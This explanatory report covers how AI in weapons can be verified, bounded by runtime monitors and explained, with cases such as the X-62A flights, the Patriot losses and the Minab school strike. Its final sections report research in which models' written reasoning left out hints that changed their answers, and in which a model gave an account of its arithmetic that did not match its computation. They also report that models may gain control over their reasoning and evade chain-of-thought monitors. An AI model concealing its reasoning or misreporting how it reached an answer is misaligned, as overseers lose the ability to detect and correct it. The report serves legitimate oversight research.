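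The ranges are also very small. In the indoor test, the camera moves on the order of a hundredth of a millimetre, and a drone's camera shakes far more than that. Training a network to withstand wider ranges lowers its accuracy. Ladner and colleagues give figures for networks that their developers had trained specially to make proofs possible, on small photographs of ten kinds of object. One network, trained to withstand changes of two brightness steps out of 255, classified 84% of images correctly, and for 66% of images there was also a proof that such changes would not alter the correct result. For a network of the same design trained to withstand changes of eight steps, the figures were 57% and 35%. A buyer who insisted on the wider proof would get a detector that is wrong much more often on ordinary images.

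Verifiers are programs too, and some have faults. The organisers counted 94 answers from the fourth-placed entry as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample. The winner had one such answer, in a set of problems with deliberately hidden counterexamples. The organisers hope eventually to require each verifier to write out its proof so that a separate program can check it.

Hardware also limits verification, because a verifier usually has to fit the network and its own intermediate calculations into the memory of one graphics chip. Vorobyov and Ilyushin split the weights between two chips and cut peak memory by 34 to 39% on some wide networks, without changing the results. This makes room for larger networks but doesn't reduce the number of cases to check.

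### Bounds on a language model's answers

The competition included sentence classifiers with about 4,000 parameters, but no model that writes text. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) uses another kind of proof for models that do. A language model gives every possible next word fragment a probability, so each complete answer to a prompt has a probability too. The paper's program follows the possible answers like the branches of a tree, always extending the most probable unfinished one. When an answer is complete, a separate program labels it acceptable or unacceptable.

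Suppose the acceptable answers found so far have a total probability of 70%, the unacceptable ones 5%, and the unfinished ones 25%. The chance of an acceptable answer is then between 70% and 95%, whatever the unfinished answers turn out to be. Further computing narrows this range, and the bounds are valid whenever the user stops. Repeated sampling could easily miss a rare bad answer, and two rounds of sampling may lead to different conclusions.

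The team applied this to five open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, far larger than any in the competition, and tested for leaked private data, insecure code and toxic language. The results they proved were mostly unfavorable. For every model and task, with 95% confidence, at least 42% of the hostile instructions in the test distribution left the chance of an acceptable answer below a chosen threshold.

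A vendor could use the same method to certify that a model is safe on a particular prompt. It would have to repeat the work for each prompt, or sample prompts and accept a statistical claim about the rest. The result also depends on the program that checks the replies. Wadhwa and colleagues note that harmfulness has no complete formal definition, so the proof covers only what that program counts as harmful. Checking that a reply contains no password from a known list is fairly easy, but checking that a battle plan is sound would take a program that could already judge battle plans.

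### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to prove things about a system's effects on the world, not just its outputs. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), whose authors include the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, proposes three components. A world model describes how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states what must or must not happen. A verifier produces a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification, provided the world model is correct.

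For example, the specification might be that a drone must never enter a no-fly zone. In the world model, the drone flies at up to 20 metres per second, reacts within half a second, slows by at least 5 metres per second every second when braking, and measures its position to within 10 metres. At top speed, it travels up to 10 metres before it reacts and up to 20²/(2 × 5), or 40, metres while braking. Adding the 10 metres of position error gives 60 metres. A verifier can therefore prove that the drone will never cross the boundary if it always starts braking when it measures 60 metres to the boundary.

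Critics object that nobody can prove that the world model is accurate. If an enemy jams satellite navigation and the position error grows to 200 metres, the drone may fly into the zone even though the proof contains no mistake. The proof depends on four assumptions that only measurement can support, and measurements made in peacetime may not hold in war. For anything more complicated than braking, engineers would probably have to train the world model on data, which brings back the original problem. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a survey of 163 works, concludes that accurate predictions alone do not show that such a model is safe, since errors in observation, memory or feedback can still lead to unsafe decisions.

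The proposal partly addresses this problem by allowing an incomplete world model that errs on the side of caution where feasible. When engineers are unsure which model is right, they can use several, or a weighted range of them. If they assume a position error of 300 metres, the drone has to start braking at 350 metres and the proof still holds despite the jamming, but the drone cannot use a much wider strip of ground. The proof also gives testers a short list of things to measure. This approach works well for braking distances, where people can name a worst case. It works much less well for a specification such as "this strike plan will not harm civilians", because nobody can list everything that might lead to harm.

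Specifications are open to the same objection. One ACAS Xu property, for example, turned out to be unnecessary. The software engineering researcher Shaw (2026) warns in *Correctness, confidence, and context*: "Don't assume that formal specifications can capture everything you care about." Much of what people expect from a system comes from habit or expertise that they never write down. An experienced drone crew may avoid flying low over a funeral even if no rule requires it.

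In 2024, Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency committed £59 million to Safeguarded AI, a programme based on these ideas. The central component is still a goal for complicated environments. In February 2026, *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* called on researchers to build agents that learn world models which a program can formally analyse. It cites encouraging partial results, including learned models whose error can be measured and methods that improve an agent's behaviour with a safety guarantee, but presents the combination as a "vision".

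### DARPA's search for guarantees

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, is pursuing a different kind of mathematical guarantee. In May 2024, it presented a programme called AI Quantified, which is meant to provide mathematical foundations for assessing generative AI and guaranteeing what it can do (DARPA, 2024). *Artificial Intelligence Quantified* describes the hypothesis that mathematics, together with better measurement, can establish which capabilities a system has, when they will or will not appear, and why. DARPA criticises current evaluations for quizzing models, because a model that answers a question correctly may fail on a reworded version.

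One group of researchers works on the theory and another tests it on large models, according to NJIT's *Artificial Intelligence Quantified (AIQ)*, a university funding notice. Kitware's *Guaranteeing Foundation Models for High-Stakes Settings* (2025) reports that the software company received $3.7 million to build evaluation tools and run tests.

For the launcher detector, success might be a theorem that uses failure rates measured in desert, scrub and grassland to set an upper limit on the failure rate in snow. But the theorem would need an assumption about how snow differs from the tested conditions, and someone would have to check that assumption in the snow.

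The programme's research is still at an early stage. Its manager, Patrick Shafto, gave a keynote, *Combining theory and benchmarks*, at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. Shafto wrote in the abstract that there is "essentially no way to guarantee or even predict performance in deployment". After a year of work, Shafto offered "promising avenues", but nothing a vendor could put in a contract.

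### Proofs written by AI

Progress has been faster with proofs about ordinary software, where people or AI models write explicit rules. The most reliable method uses a proof checker such as Lean, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the ones before. These proofs used to be expensive. The developers of seL4, an operating-system kernel of fewer than 10,000 lines, finished proving it correct in 2009 after about 20 person-years of work. As of late 2026, AI models can write long proofs that such checkers accept, so a vendor can afford them for much more of its code. Customers do not need to trust the AI model that wrote a proof, because they can run the checker themselves.

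Much of the software in a weapon would benefit from such proofs. Vendors could prove that the code always compares a target's coordinates with the no-strike list correctly, that no sequence of button presses releases a missile without the operator's consent, or that a malformed radio message cannot crash the flight computer. Each proof would be a complete guarantee about one part of the system, provided that the hardware works as the proof assumes.

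AI helps less with the trained detector. It can help people write better verifiers. Vibecheck, the runner-up in the 2026 competition, came from a university team that built it in two months with Anthropic's Claude Code, and the organisers marked none of its main-track answers wrong, according to Ladner and colleagues. But no AI model can prove that a detector finds every launcher if the detector misses some, and nobody has yet defined "launcher" in terms of pixels.

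When proofs are easier to produce, mistakes in the specification also matter more, because the checker verifies the proof, not whether the theorem is the one the buyer needed. "The weapon never fires into a zone on the list" is true of a weapon whose list failed to load, because the list is empty. Shaw recalls a similar gap from July 2024, when the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty data file that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. The company had validated its last code release in February, but the July update contained only data.

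## Limits and human approval around the model

Engineers can prove a good deal about the drone, even though nobody can prove that its launcher detector will recognise every launcher. If the missile's release mechanism locks whenever the drone is outside a set area, the drone will not fire outside that area, however bad the detector is. In this approach, called runtime assurance, a simple, checked component overrides the model when it nears a set limit.

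The method already saves human pilots. In May 2016 a student pilot fainted over Arizona in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The F-16 dived from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while the instructor shouted over the radio to pull out. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes how the jet's automatic ground collision avoidance system then levelled the wings and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The system only had to calculate that the jet was about to hit the ground, not detect that the pilot was unconscious. That calculation is the same when a neural network is flying.

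### How runtime assurance works

The design has three parts: a complex controller that nobody can fully verify, a monitor, and a simple fallback manoeuvre. The controller proposes a command many times a second. Each time, the monitor uses the aircraft's position and speed to calculate whether the fallback could still keep the aircraft within its limits after that command. If it could, the command goes through; otherwise the fallback takes over and the aircraft brakes, climbs or turns away.

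The monitor has to act before the aircraft reaches the limit. A car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour has not hit anything yet, as Hobbs and colleagues point out, but no braking can save it. Take the drone from the earlier proof, which had to start braking 60 metres from a no-fly zone when flying at 20 metres per second. At a speed of *v* metres per second, the distances for reacting, braking and position error add up to

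0.5*v* + *v*²/10 + 10

metres. At 10 metres per second, that is only 25 metres. Because the monitor recalculates the distance at every check, a slow drone can work much closer to the boundary than a fixed 60-metre rule would allow.

The drone never reaches a point where it is too late to brake, because it starts where it can still stop and the monitor lets a command through only if the drone will still be able to stop afterwards. Otherwise, the drone brakes. This guarantee does not depend on how the model chose its commands, so it holds even for a badly trained model or one with a backdoor, provided that the model cannot tamper with the monitor. Testers would have to measure the detection rate again for each retrained version, but the proof about the zone would still hold. This may be the method's greatest attraction for a department that wants new models in service within 30 days.

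The monitor can also fail, a problem Hobbs and colleagues describe as "who checks the checker?" The usual answer is to keep the monitor and fallback simple enough to verify with the proof methods that do not work on the detector. The extra parts also add cost and give an attacker more to target, so Hobbs and colleagues advise against the method where a simple controller could do the whole job. They also distinguish safety from reliability. For example, a drone could stay within its limits by turning back at every boundary, yet fail at its task because it never finds a launcher.

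### The X-62A

The best-documented military example is the X-62A, an F-16 modified for testing flight software. Between December 2022 and September 2023, the Air Force's Test Pilot School and DARPA made 21 test flights in it with AI agents. The teams made more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software, according to Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*. The agents flew mock dogfights against a crewed F-16, starting with defensive manoeuvres and then making nose-to-nose passes within 2,000 feet at 1,200 miles an hour.

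Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues explain in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network* (2022) that the test system on the AI-flown F-16 confines experiments to part of the jet's normal flying range, which leaves a safety pilot room to recover. If the jet crosses certain limits, automatic trips switch off the experimental software and restore the ordinary F-16 controls. Safety pilots could also disengage the AI themselves. Two of them sat in the cockpit and never had to take over, according to Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024). Officials declined to say how often the AI won the dogfights.

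The software changes averaged almost 5,000 lines per flight. Engineers could work at that pace because the crew's safety did not depend on the new code being right. The flights are much weaker evidence about the AI itself. By the formula for failure-free tests, 21 flights without a takeover show with 95% confidence only that pilots would need to step in on fewer than about 13% of flights. The formula also assumes that the software did not change between flights.

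A later trial put the limits themselves under attack. In September 2024 a human pilot flew the X-62A and deliberately tried to break limits on altitude, area and g-force, while a program called Guardrails enforced them. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe how it mixes the pilot's command with the fallback instead of switching abruptly between them. The fallback's share is

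λ = e^(−β*h*),

where *h* is the remaining safety margin and β is a number the engineers choose. With β = 1, a margin of 3 gives the fallback a share of 5%, and a margin of 0.1 gives it 90%. At the limit its share is 100%.

Guardrails completed all 14 tests over five flights. It kept the jet between 18,700 and 22,700 feet and inside its area, even when the pilot rolled hard towards the boundary. But the measured g-force exceeded its limit by fractions of a g. Guardrails had capped the commanded force correctly, but its mathematical model simplified how the jet's controls respond. Singletary and colleagues say a wider margin or a better model would fix this. The flights did not include an AI pilot, though *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) had tested similar limits around a neural network in a simulated X-62A.

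The Air Force wants more than a thousand uncrewed aircraft to fly alongside its fighters. The first two prototypes, General Atomics' YFQ-42A and Anduril's YFQ-44A, first flew in August and October 2025. Neither has a cockpit, so the last safeguard has to be either onboard software or an operator using a radio link that an enemy may jam. The X-62A flights also left out much of what such aircraft will meet, and *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists real-world sensors, contested environments and uncooperative opponents. DARPA's follow-on programme, AIR, is meant to study several aircraft working together with incomplete information, and the Air Force has been adapting more F-16s as test aircraft. When Breaking Defense covered the dogfights, the school's commandant, James Valpiani, was concerned that there was no way to certify an aircraft controlled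 by machine learning.

### Which limits a monitor can enforce

Runtime assurance works when a dependable instrument can measure how close the system is to a limit and when a safe fallback exists. The table applies this to an armed drone.

| Limit | What the monitor reads | Fallback | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum altitude | Altimeter and terrain map | Climb | A faulty altimeter or an outdated map |
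| Permitted area | Navigation system | Turn back and lock the weapon | Jamming or false satellite signals |
| Permitted time | Clock | Lock the weapon | A clock fault |
| Rate of fire | Count of missiles released | Lock the weapon | A counting fault |
| No civilians at the target | Another model's reading of the image | Hold fire | Whatever misled the first model |

A limit on a drone's rate of fire is useful because it lets the vendor promise a maximum number of mistaken strikes an hour, even though the vendor can't promise that the detector is right. If the drone can release at most two missiles an hour and the detector wrongly flags every lorry on a motorway, the drone can fire at no more than two of them before someone has had an hour to notice.

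No instrument measures whether a person is a civilian, and an image may not show it, just as it may not show whether a target is lawful. A monitor that checks for civilians would need its own trained model, which would have its own failure rate. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) warn in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* that errors in perception carry over into the scene description a monitor uses. They want perception components to report "unknown" when they are too uncertain. This would help if the software could estimate its uncertainty reliably, but the missile-recognition program in the Air Force trial gave high confidence scores to answers that were mostly wrong.

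A second detector of a different kind can also help. If each detector misses one person in 100 and their misses are independent, both will miss the same person only once in 10,000 cases. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026), which extends runtime assurance to perception in autonomous vehicles, notes that varied algorithms or sensors share fewer causes of failure. This approach suits obstacle detection because obstacles are physical objects that a laser can measure. But two detectors that see a man carrying a long object may still both be wrong about whether he is a fighter.

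Holding fire can also be a dangerous fallback. It may get a crew killed when they are defending a base against missiles, whereas for the launcher drone it protects bystanders and at worst means a missed target.

### The Patriot losses of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado on 23 March, killing both crew members, and an American F/A-18 on 2 April, killing its pilot.

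A person decided to fire at the Tornado. The British Ministry of Defence's inquiry found that the Patriot's software had classified the jet as a missile that homes in on radars, and that the crew had about a minute to decide. The Tornado's identification signal had probably failed. The crew had trained to recognise threats but not to spot false alarms. With an apparent missile coming at them, they had little reason to overrule the software.

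In the second case, it is doubtful that anyone approved the shot. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), the software reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. An officer ordered the launchers made ready but did not order anyone to fire. Because the battery was in automatic mode, it fired once its launchers were ready.

In 2005 the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, concluded that the Patriot's operating procedures were largely automatic and that operators had learned to trust the software. That made sense for a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq the batteries faced only nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. Even a small error rate matters when almost everything in view is harmless. The board also credited the Patriot with eight confirmed successes and one probable success against the nine missiles, so the system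 did its main job well.

### Over-reliance on automated advice

Psychologists have reproduced this kind of error in the laboratory. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students watch gauges in a simulated flight task. Some had a computer aid that was usually, but not always, right. When the aid failed to mention an event, students with the aid noticed it 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without one. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it about 65% of the time, although the gauges contradicted it and the students had been told that the gauges were reliable.

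Experiments with students may overstate over-reliance on AI because students lack soldiers' training, or understate it because they are not under fire. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024) reports an experiment in which 9,000 adults in nine countries identified aircraft with advice from a human or an AI. People with the least experience of AI tended to distrust it, while those with a little knowledge were the most prone to over-reliance, which levelled off as knowledge grew. Training may therefore reduce over-reliance. Explanations on the operator's screen might too, but that needs separate evidence.

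### How many flags an operator can check

Even an operator with perfect judgement needs time to check each flag. Suppose a proper check takes three minutes, enough to zoom in, compare an older image and look up the location on the no-strike list, so one operator can check 20 flags an hour. In the earlier example of a region with 100,000 vehicles, the detector raised 1,098 flags, which would take one operator 55 hours. If flags arrive at 120 an hour, one operator has only 30 seconds for each, and a team needs at least six people to check them all properly.

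Operators in a hurry also make more mistakes, and launchers are so rare that even a fairly good operator would approve many strikes on other vehicles. Only 99 of the 1,098 flags were correct. An operator who approves 95% of the real launchers and rejects 90% of the false flags would approve strikes on about 94 launchers and 100 other vehicles, so more than half of the strikes would hit the wrong vehicle. The operator would have to reject 99% of the false flags to reduce the number of wrong strikes to about 10.

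Proving that a drone cannot fire a missile without an operator's consent does not establish how well operators catch the system's mistakes. Testers have to measure how many wrongly flagged targets operators reject at the pace they will face in war. A rejection rate measured at ten flags an hour may not hold at 120.

People also make fatal mistakes under pressure without AI. O'Connor (2026) recalls in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people aboard in 1988, and that investigators blamed errors by overwhelmed personnel. Human approval is still worth having because a person may catch what the model missed, but how well it works depends on how quickly that person has to decide.

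### The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, an American strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. O'Connor reports that 156 civilians were killed, including 120 children, while Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 adults killed.

American forces planned the opening strikes with the Maven Smart System, Palantir's software for combining intelligence and choosing targets. It helped them hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours and 13,000 within a month, according to O'Connor. The 24-hour figure averages one target every 86 seconds. Reviewing 1,000 targets for half an hour each would have taken 500 hours, or a day's work for about 63 analysts. The strike rate does not show how long the reviews took, because planners can prepare targets long before a war. But Steven Feldstein,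 a former State Department official, told O'Connor that the time for reviewing targets was "exceedingly small".

The school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound. American databases still listed the school as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, according to *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026), which is based largely on Bloomberg's reporting. For years, satellite images had shown separate walls and entrances, a playground and sports markings. Some analysts had noticed, but no one corrected the main targeting database. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, the military missed a note saying the site was a school.

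Reports disagree about how much AI contributed to the Iran school strike. In March, Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reported that, according to its sources, people were at fault. The article adds that reviewers with outdated information had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared new satellite images with old ones. In September, Bloomberg's sources attributed the strike to old intelligence, a wrong classification of the site, compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI. IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike That Killed 123 Iranian* (2026) adds cuts to the staff who work on preventing civilian harm. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

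Outlook India reported in September that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. The Next Web reported in June that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said a human makes the final decision, and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

The Pentagon could settle some of this by publishing the findings of its investigation. It opened a formal investigation in March, and Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, received the findings in April, according to KEYT. A Central Command official said the later delay was because the failures went back years and needed more examination. Lawmakers demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*), but the Pentagon had still not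 published them by 26 November.

The public evidence doesn't establish that a model misread an image of the school. If Maven recommended the site because the database listed it as a military base, the software processed a false record correctly. The missile apparently hit the place it was aimed at. Every component could have met its specification, and the strike would still have killed the children. In that case, the strike would not have breached a vendor's guarantee about the model, and a monitor enforcing a no-strike list would have helped only if the school had been on the list. Such errors in the records become more dangerous as the number of targets grows. If one record in 1,000 is wrong, a campaign against 13,000 targets will hit about 13 wrong places.

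Speed may also have removed chances to catch the mistake. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, told Air & Space Forces Magazine (*Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*) that conventional planning involves many specialists, who check one another's work. The House Armed Services Committee's version of the 2027 defence bill would extend Directive 3000.09 to software that helps plan strikes and select targets. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for a narrower extension, to software that can itself select and engage targets without further human intervention.

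Three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform had displayed repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, and that staff had ignored them for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. A vendor could replace such warnings with a limit. Because a record's age is easy to measure, software could refuse to pass on any target that nobody has checked against new images within, say, 90 days, unless a named officer signs an exception. The vendor could prove that the software enforces this limit.

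Such a limit would not guarantee that the person looking at the new image recognises a playground. It would also delay some legitimate strikes and require more analysts. But it is a specific safeguard that the Pentagon could put in a contract. Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for features that protect civilians, "so they don't get them".

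## What an explanation of a model's output can show

An explanation is an account of why a model gave an output, and its value depends on who receives it and what that person has to do next. If an outdated record led to the strike on the school in Minab, the most useful explanation for an investigator would be a log of which record the software used and who had last checked it. An account of how a network turns pixels into scores would not have helped the investigator, and an operator with 30 seconds to approve a flag could not use either explanation.

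| Who asks | What they must decide | What would help | How to test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Whether to approve this flag | Signs that this flag is wrong | Count right and wrong approvals with and without the explanation |
| Commander | Whether to use the system on this mission | The conditions in which it tends to fail | Have commanders predict failures, then run trials |
| Investigator | What caused an accident | Stored inputs, software versions and logs | Rerun the case and compare the output |
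| Engineer | What to change | The part of the image or network behind an error | Change that part and see whether the error goes away |

*Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, similarly distinguishes between auditing a model before deployment, monitoring it in use and investigating incidents afterwards.

Commanders want reasons for a plan. In an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point, Army project officer Thom Hawkins recalls that a soldier expected a punch in the face for recommending a plan "because the computer said so". Hawkins suggests that staff question such a plan and revise it with the software. The commander could then check the reasons against the map, as with a staff officer's plan, without knowing how the model arrived at them.

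### Models simple enough to read

Some models need no separate explanation because a person can follow the whole calculation. Suppose a program gives a vehicle 3 points for a cylinder longer than 8 metres, 2 for at least four axles and 1 for a support vehicle nearby, and flags anything with 5 points or more. An engineer can see from this list that the program will flag a large fuel tanker, even if nobody has tested it on one. Predictions about untested cases are the hardest kind to make for a trained detector.

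An evaluator can check that such a model is readable by giving people the rules and some new cases and asking them to work out the result. But the points depend on finding the cylinder and counting the axles in the image, and today the system that does this is usually a trained network, which is not easy to read.

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who wants readable models in all high-stakes decisions, co-wrote *This Looks Like That* (2019) with Chen, Li and others. It describes a network that identifies birds by comparing parts of a photograph with stored patches from its training photographs. The network displays the matching patches and adds up their similarity scores to reach its answer. But it measures similarity in its own internal numbers, and Hoffmann and colleagues showed in 2021 that it can match patches that do not look alike to a person. An analyst who saw a launcher's wheel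 next to a stored picture of a wheel would still not know which of their features the network had matched.

### Heat maps over images

A heat map colours the parts of an image that most affected the score. The simplest method calculates, for each pixel, how much the score would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. Another popular method, Grad-CAM, uses one of the network's last layers, which in a common design divides a picture of 224 by 224 pixels into a 7 by 7 grid of cells, each 32 pixels wide. If a pixel covers 30 centimetres of ground, a cell covers almost 10 metres, so one highlighted cell can contain most of a launcher and some of the ground around it.

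Suppose most launchers in the training images stood on concrete pads, and the detector learned to rely on the pads. It gives a new image a score of 0.91. The analyst opens the heat map, sees a red patch over the launcher and accepts the result. An engineer then paints over the launcher in concrete grey, and the score is still 0.86, above the threshold of 0.8. When the engineer instead moves the launcher to bare sand, the score drops to 0.35. The detector was finding pads, much as Shaya's radar networks identified vehicles from the soil around them. The heat map was correct, since the red patch also covered the pad, but the analyst had assumed that the red stood for the launcher.

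Some heat maps hardly depend on the network. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the weights of trained networks with random numbers, layer by layer from the output backwards, and redrew the maps at each stage. A network with random weights cannot recognise anything, so its map should look different. The maps from Grad-CAM and the simple pixel method changed, but those from Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative effects on the way back through the network, stayed the same no matter how many layers the researchers randomised.

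Integrated Gradients is a method that adds up each pixel's effect on the model's score as the image fades in from a blank one. Its plus and minus signs, which show whether a pixel raised or lowered the score, became meaningless almost as soon as the model's top layers were randomized. But a viewer could still make out the bird from the photograph in the method's output, because the method multiplies each pixel's effect by the pixel's own value.

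The researchers also trained networks on images with shuffled labels. These networks memorised more than 95% of their training images but could only guess on new ones. Some of their heat maps still marked plausible parts of the picture, as did an edge detector, a standard program that traces outlines without any training. A launcher has sharp outlines, so a method that mostly traces edges will highlight it regardless of what the target-detection model relies on.

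*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the results of such tests depend on the task. It used pictures with two objects, only one of which determined the label, and Guided Backpropagation passed by marking the right one. A method that fails the original test may therefore still be useful for some purposes, but this result gives a buyer no reason to skip the test. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) adapts both randomisation tests to software that locates objects, which is close to what the launcher detector does.

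The reply also suggests that the vendor could train a copy of the detector on images in which only a painted mark determines the label, then check whether the heat map highlights the mark. The tester would know what a correct heat map should look like in this case, which nobody knows for an ordinary launcher image.

Blanking out the outlined area is another reasonable test, but a grey rectangle may lower the score just because the training images contained none. The tester should therefore also blank out an area of the same size elsewhere in the image and compare the two drops in score.

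### Scores for each feature

When a model's inputs are separate measurements, such as a vehicle's length and speed, software can divide the credit for the model's score among them. The best-known method, SHAP, adds the measurements one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much each one changes the score. Suppose a program gives a vehicle a score of 0.1 with no information, 0.3 with only the number of wheels, 0.5 with only the presence of a long tube, and 0.9 with both. The wheels add 0.2 if they come first and 0.4 if they come last, so their share is 0.3. The tube adds 0.4 if it comes first and 0.6 if it comes last, so its share is 0.5. The shares add up to 0.8, the difference between the score with both measurements (0.9) and the score with neither (0.1).

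This sum makes the method look rigorous, but users can't use it to answer the questions they usually have. A program that scores vehicles by length alone might give a 12-metre vehicle 0.8 and a reference group of vehicles 0.3 on average. Length's share is then 0.5, the whole difference, because length is the only feature. The share would be 0.5 whether the score kept rising for longer vehicles or collapsed just above 12 metres, so an analyst can't tell from it whether the program would also flag a 13-metre launcher. A share of zero can also mislead. If an 8-metre vehicle scores exactly the average of 0.3, its length gets a share of zero, even if another half metre would change the score sharply.

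Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved a general version of this in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. Their proof covers every method whose shares add up in this way and that treats features separately when they do not interact, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. It applies to any type of model that can take many different shapes, as ordinary neural networks can. Suppose an engineer uses a rule based on the shares to decide whether a model is sensitive to a feature, and the rule detects sensitivity at least 80% of the time for every sensitive model. The theorem implies that no false-alarm rate below 80% can be guaranteed for insensitive models. Guessing "sensitive" at random 80% of the time, without looking at the model, gives the same guarantee.

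A worst-case proof doesn't show how the methods perform on networks that people actually train, so the researchers also ran experiments on eight standard data sets. For each data set, they trained 10 networks and took 20 examples. They changed one feature at a time to see how the output responded, then compared this with what the shares implied. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing at predicting whether raising a feature would raise the output and whether the feature mattered at all. Simpler methods sometimes did better on tables of numbers, but on images every method tested was about as good as guessing. However, the image test treated single pixels as features, and a heat map might be better at showing whether a whole launcher or pad affected the score.

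Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding on the exact question and then running the model many times to answer it. The engineer who moved the launcher off its pad did this on a small scale. Testing 200 launchers against 20 backgrounds takes 4,000 images, which a computer can check in 40 seconds at 100 images a second. The result is a plain statement, such as "the score fell below the threshold in 70% of images when we removed the pad", and the Pentagon can repeat the test. The result holds only for the backgrounds the testers thought to include.

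Retraining a detector can also change which features it relies on. A launcher's length and the length of its shadow carry nearly the same information, so one version may rely on the first and the next on the second, with equal accuracy. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of such features can at once be true to each model, stay the same across equally good models and put every feature in order. If a vendor's explanations never change between versions, they may not fit some of those versions.

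### Looking inside the network

Engineers can also study what the network's internal parts do, which is called interpretability. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers train a second network to split the first one's activity into many more signals, each off most of the time. They then look at which inputs switch each signal on. If one signal comes on for concrete pads, an engineer can force it to zero and see whether the scores for launchers fall. Without that test, the label "concrete pad" is only a guess about what the signal does.

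The signals leave out much of what a model computes. In *Extracting Concepts from GPT-4* (2024), OpenAI split activity in its language model GPT-4 into 16 million signals. When the researchers ran the model on activity rebuilt from those signals, it performed like a model trained with about a tenth of the computing power. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) traced how one signal leads to another as a model produces an answer. The team got satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts it tried, and even then the tracing covered only part of the computation.

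Both figures are old for such a fast-moving field, and neither is a percentage of the computation explained, which has no agreed measure. But developers still do not rely on these tools alone. In November 2026, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* described a model's internal activity as one possible source for monitoring, and added that the company had so far also relied on the reasoning that models write out. Interpretability can already help an engineer find and confirm a particular shortcut, but it cannot show that a detector has no others, since they may be in the part of the computation that the tools leave out.

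Anthropic's work also shows why a model's own account of how it reached an answer is not enough. When its model Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, one path through the network estimated the sum while another worked out the last digit. Asked how it had got 95, the model described the method taught in school, adding the ones and carrying the 1. This explanation was plausible, but it did not match the computation.

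### A language model's written reasoning

Many language models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which researchers call a chain of thought. A model does a limited amount of computation for each word fragment but can draw on everything it has already written, so it can use the text to store intermediate results on a hard problem. If a model needs these steps to reach its answer, a person or another program can learn something about its reasoning by reading them. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), by Korbak, Balesni, Bengio and others from many organisations, calls this a promising way to detect an intention to misbehave, but warns that some misbehaviour will escape notice and that the opportunity may not last.

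An evaluator can test whether a model's written reasoning leaves out something that affected its answer. Anthropic did this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by adding hints to questions. When a hint had changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1's 39% of the time. To test a planning tool, an evaluator could add a note that the commander prefers the northern route. If the recommendation then switches to the north but the reasoning mentions only terrain and fuel, the staff have received an explanation that omits the reason for the switch.

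The evidence on how far to trust such text changed during 2026. In March, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that leading models were poor at shaping their written reasoning on request. This was reassuring because a model that cannot control its written reasoning cannot easily hide anything in it. By November, OpenAI had found that better initial training and some design changes make a model better at reasoning without writing, and that later stages of training can increase its control over what it writes. OpenAI calls its measures of both abilities imperfect, but expects more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their reasoning.

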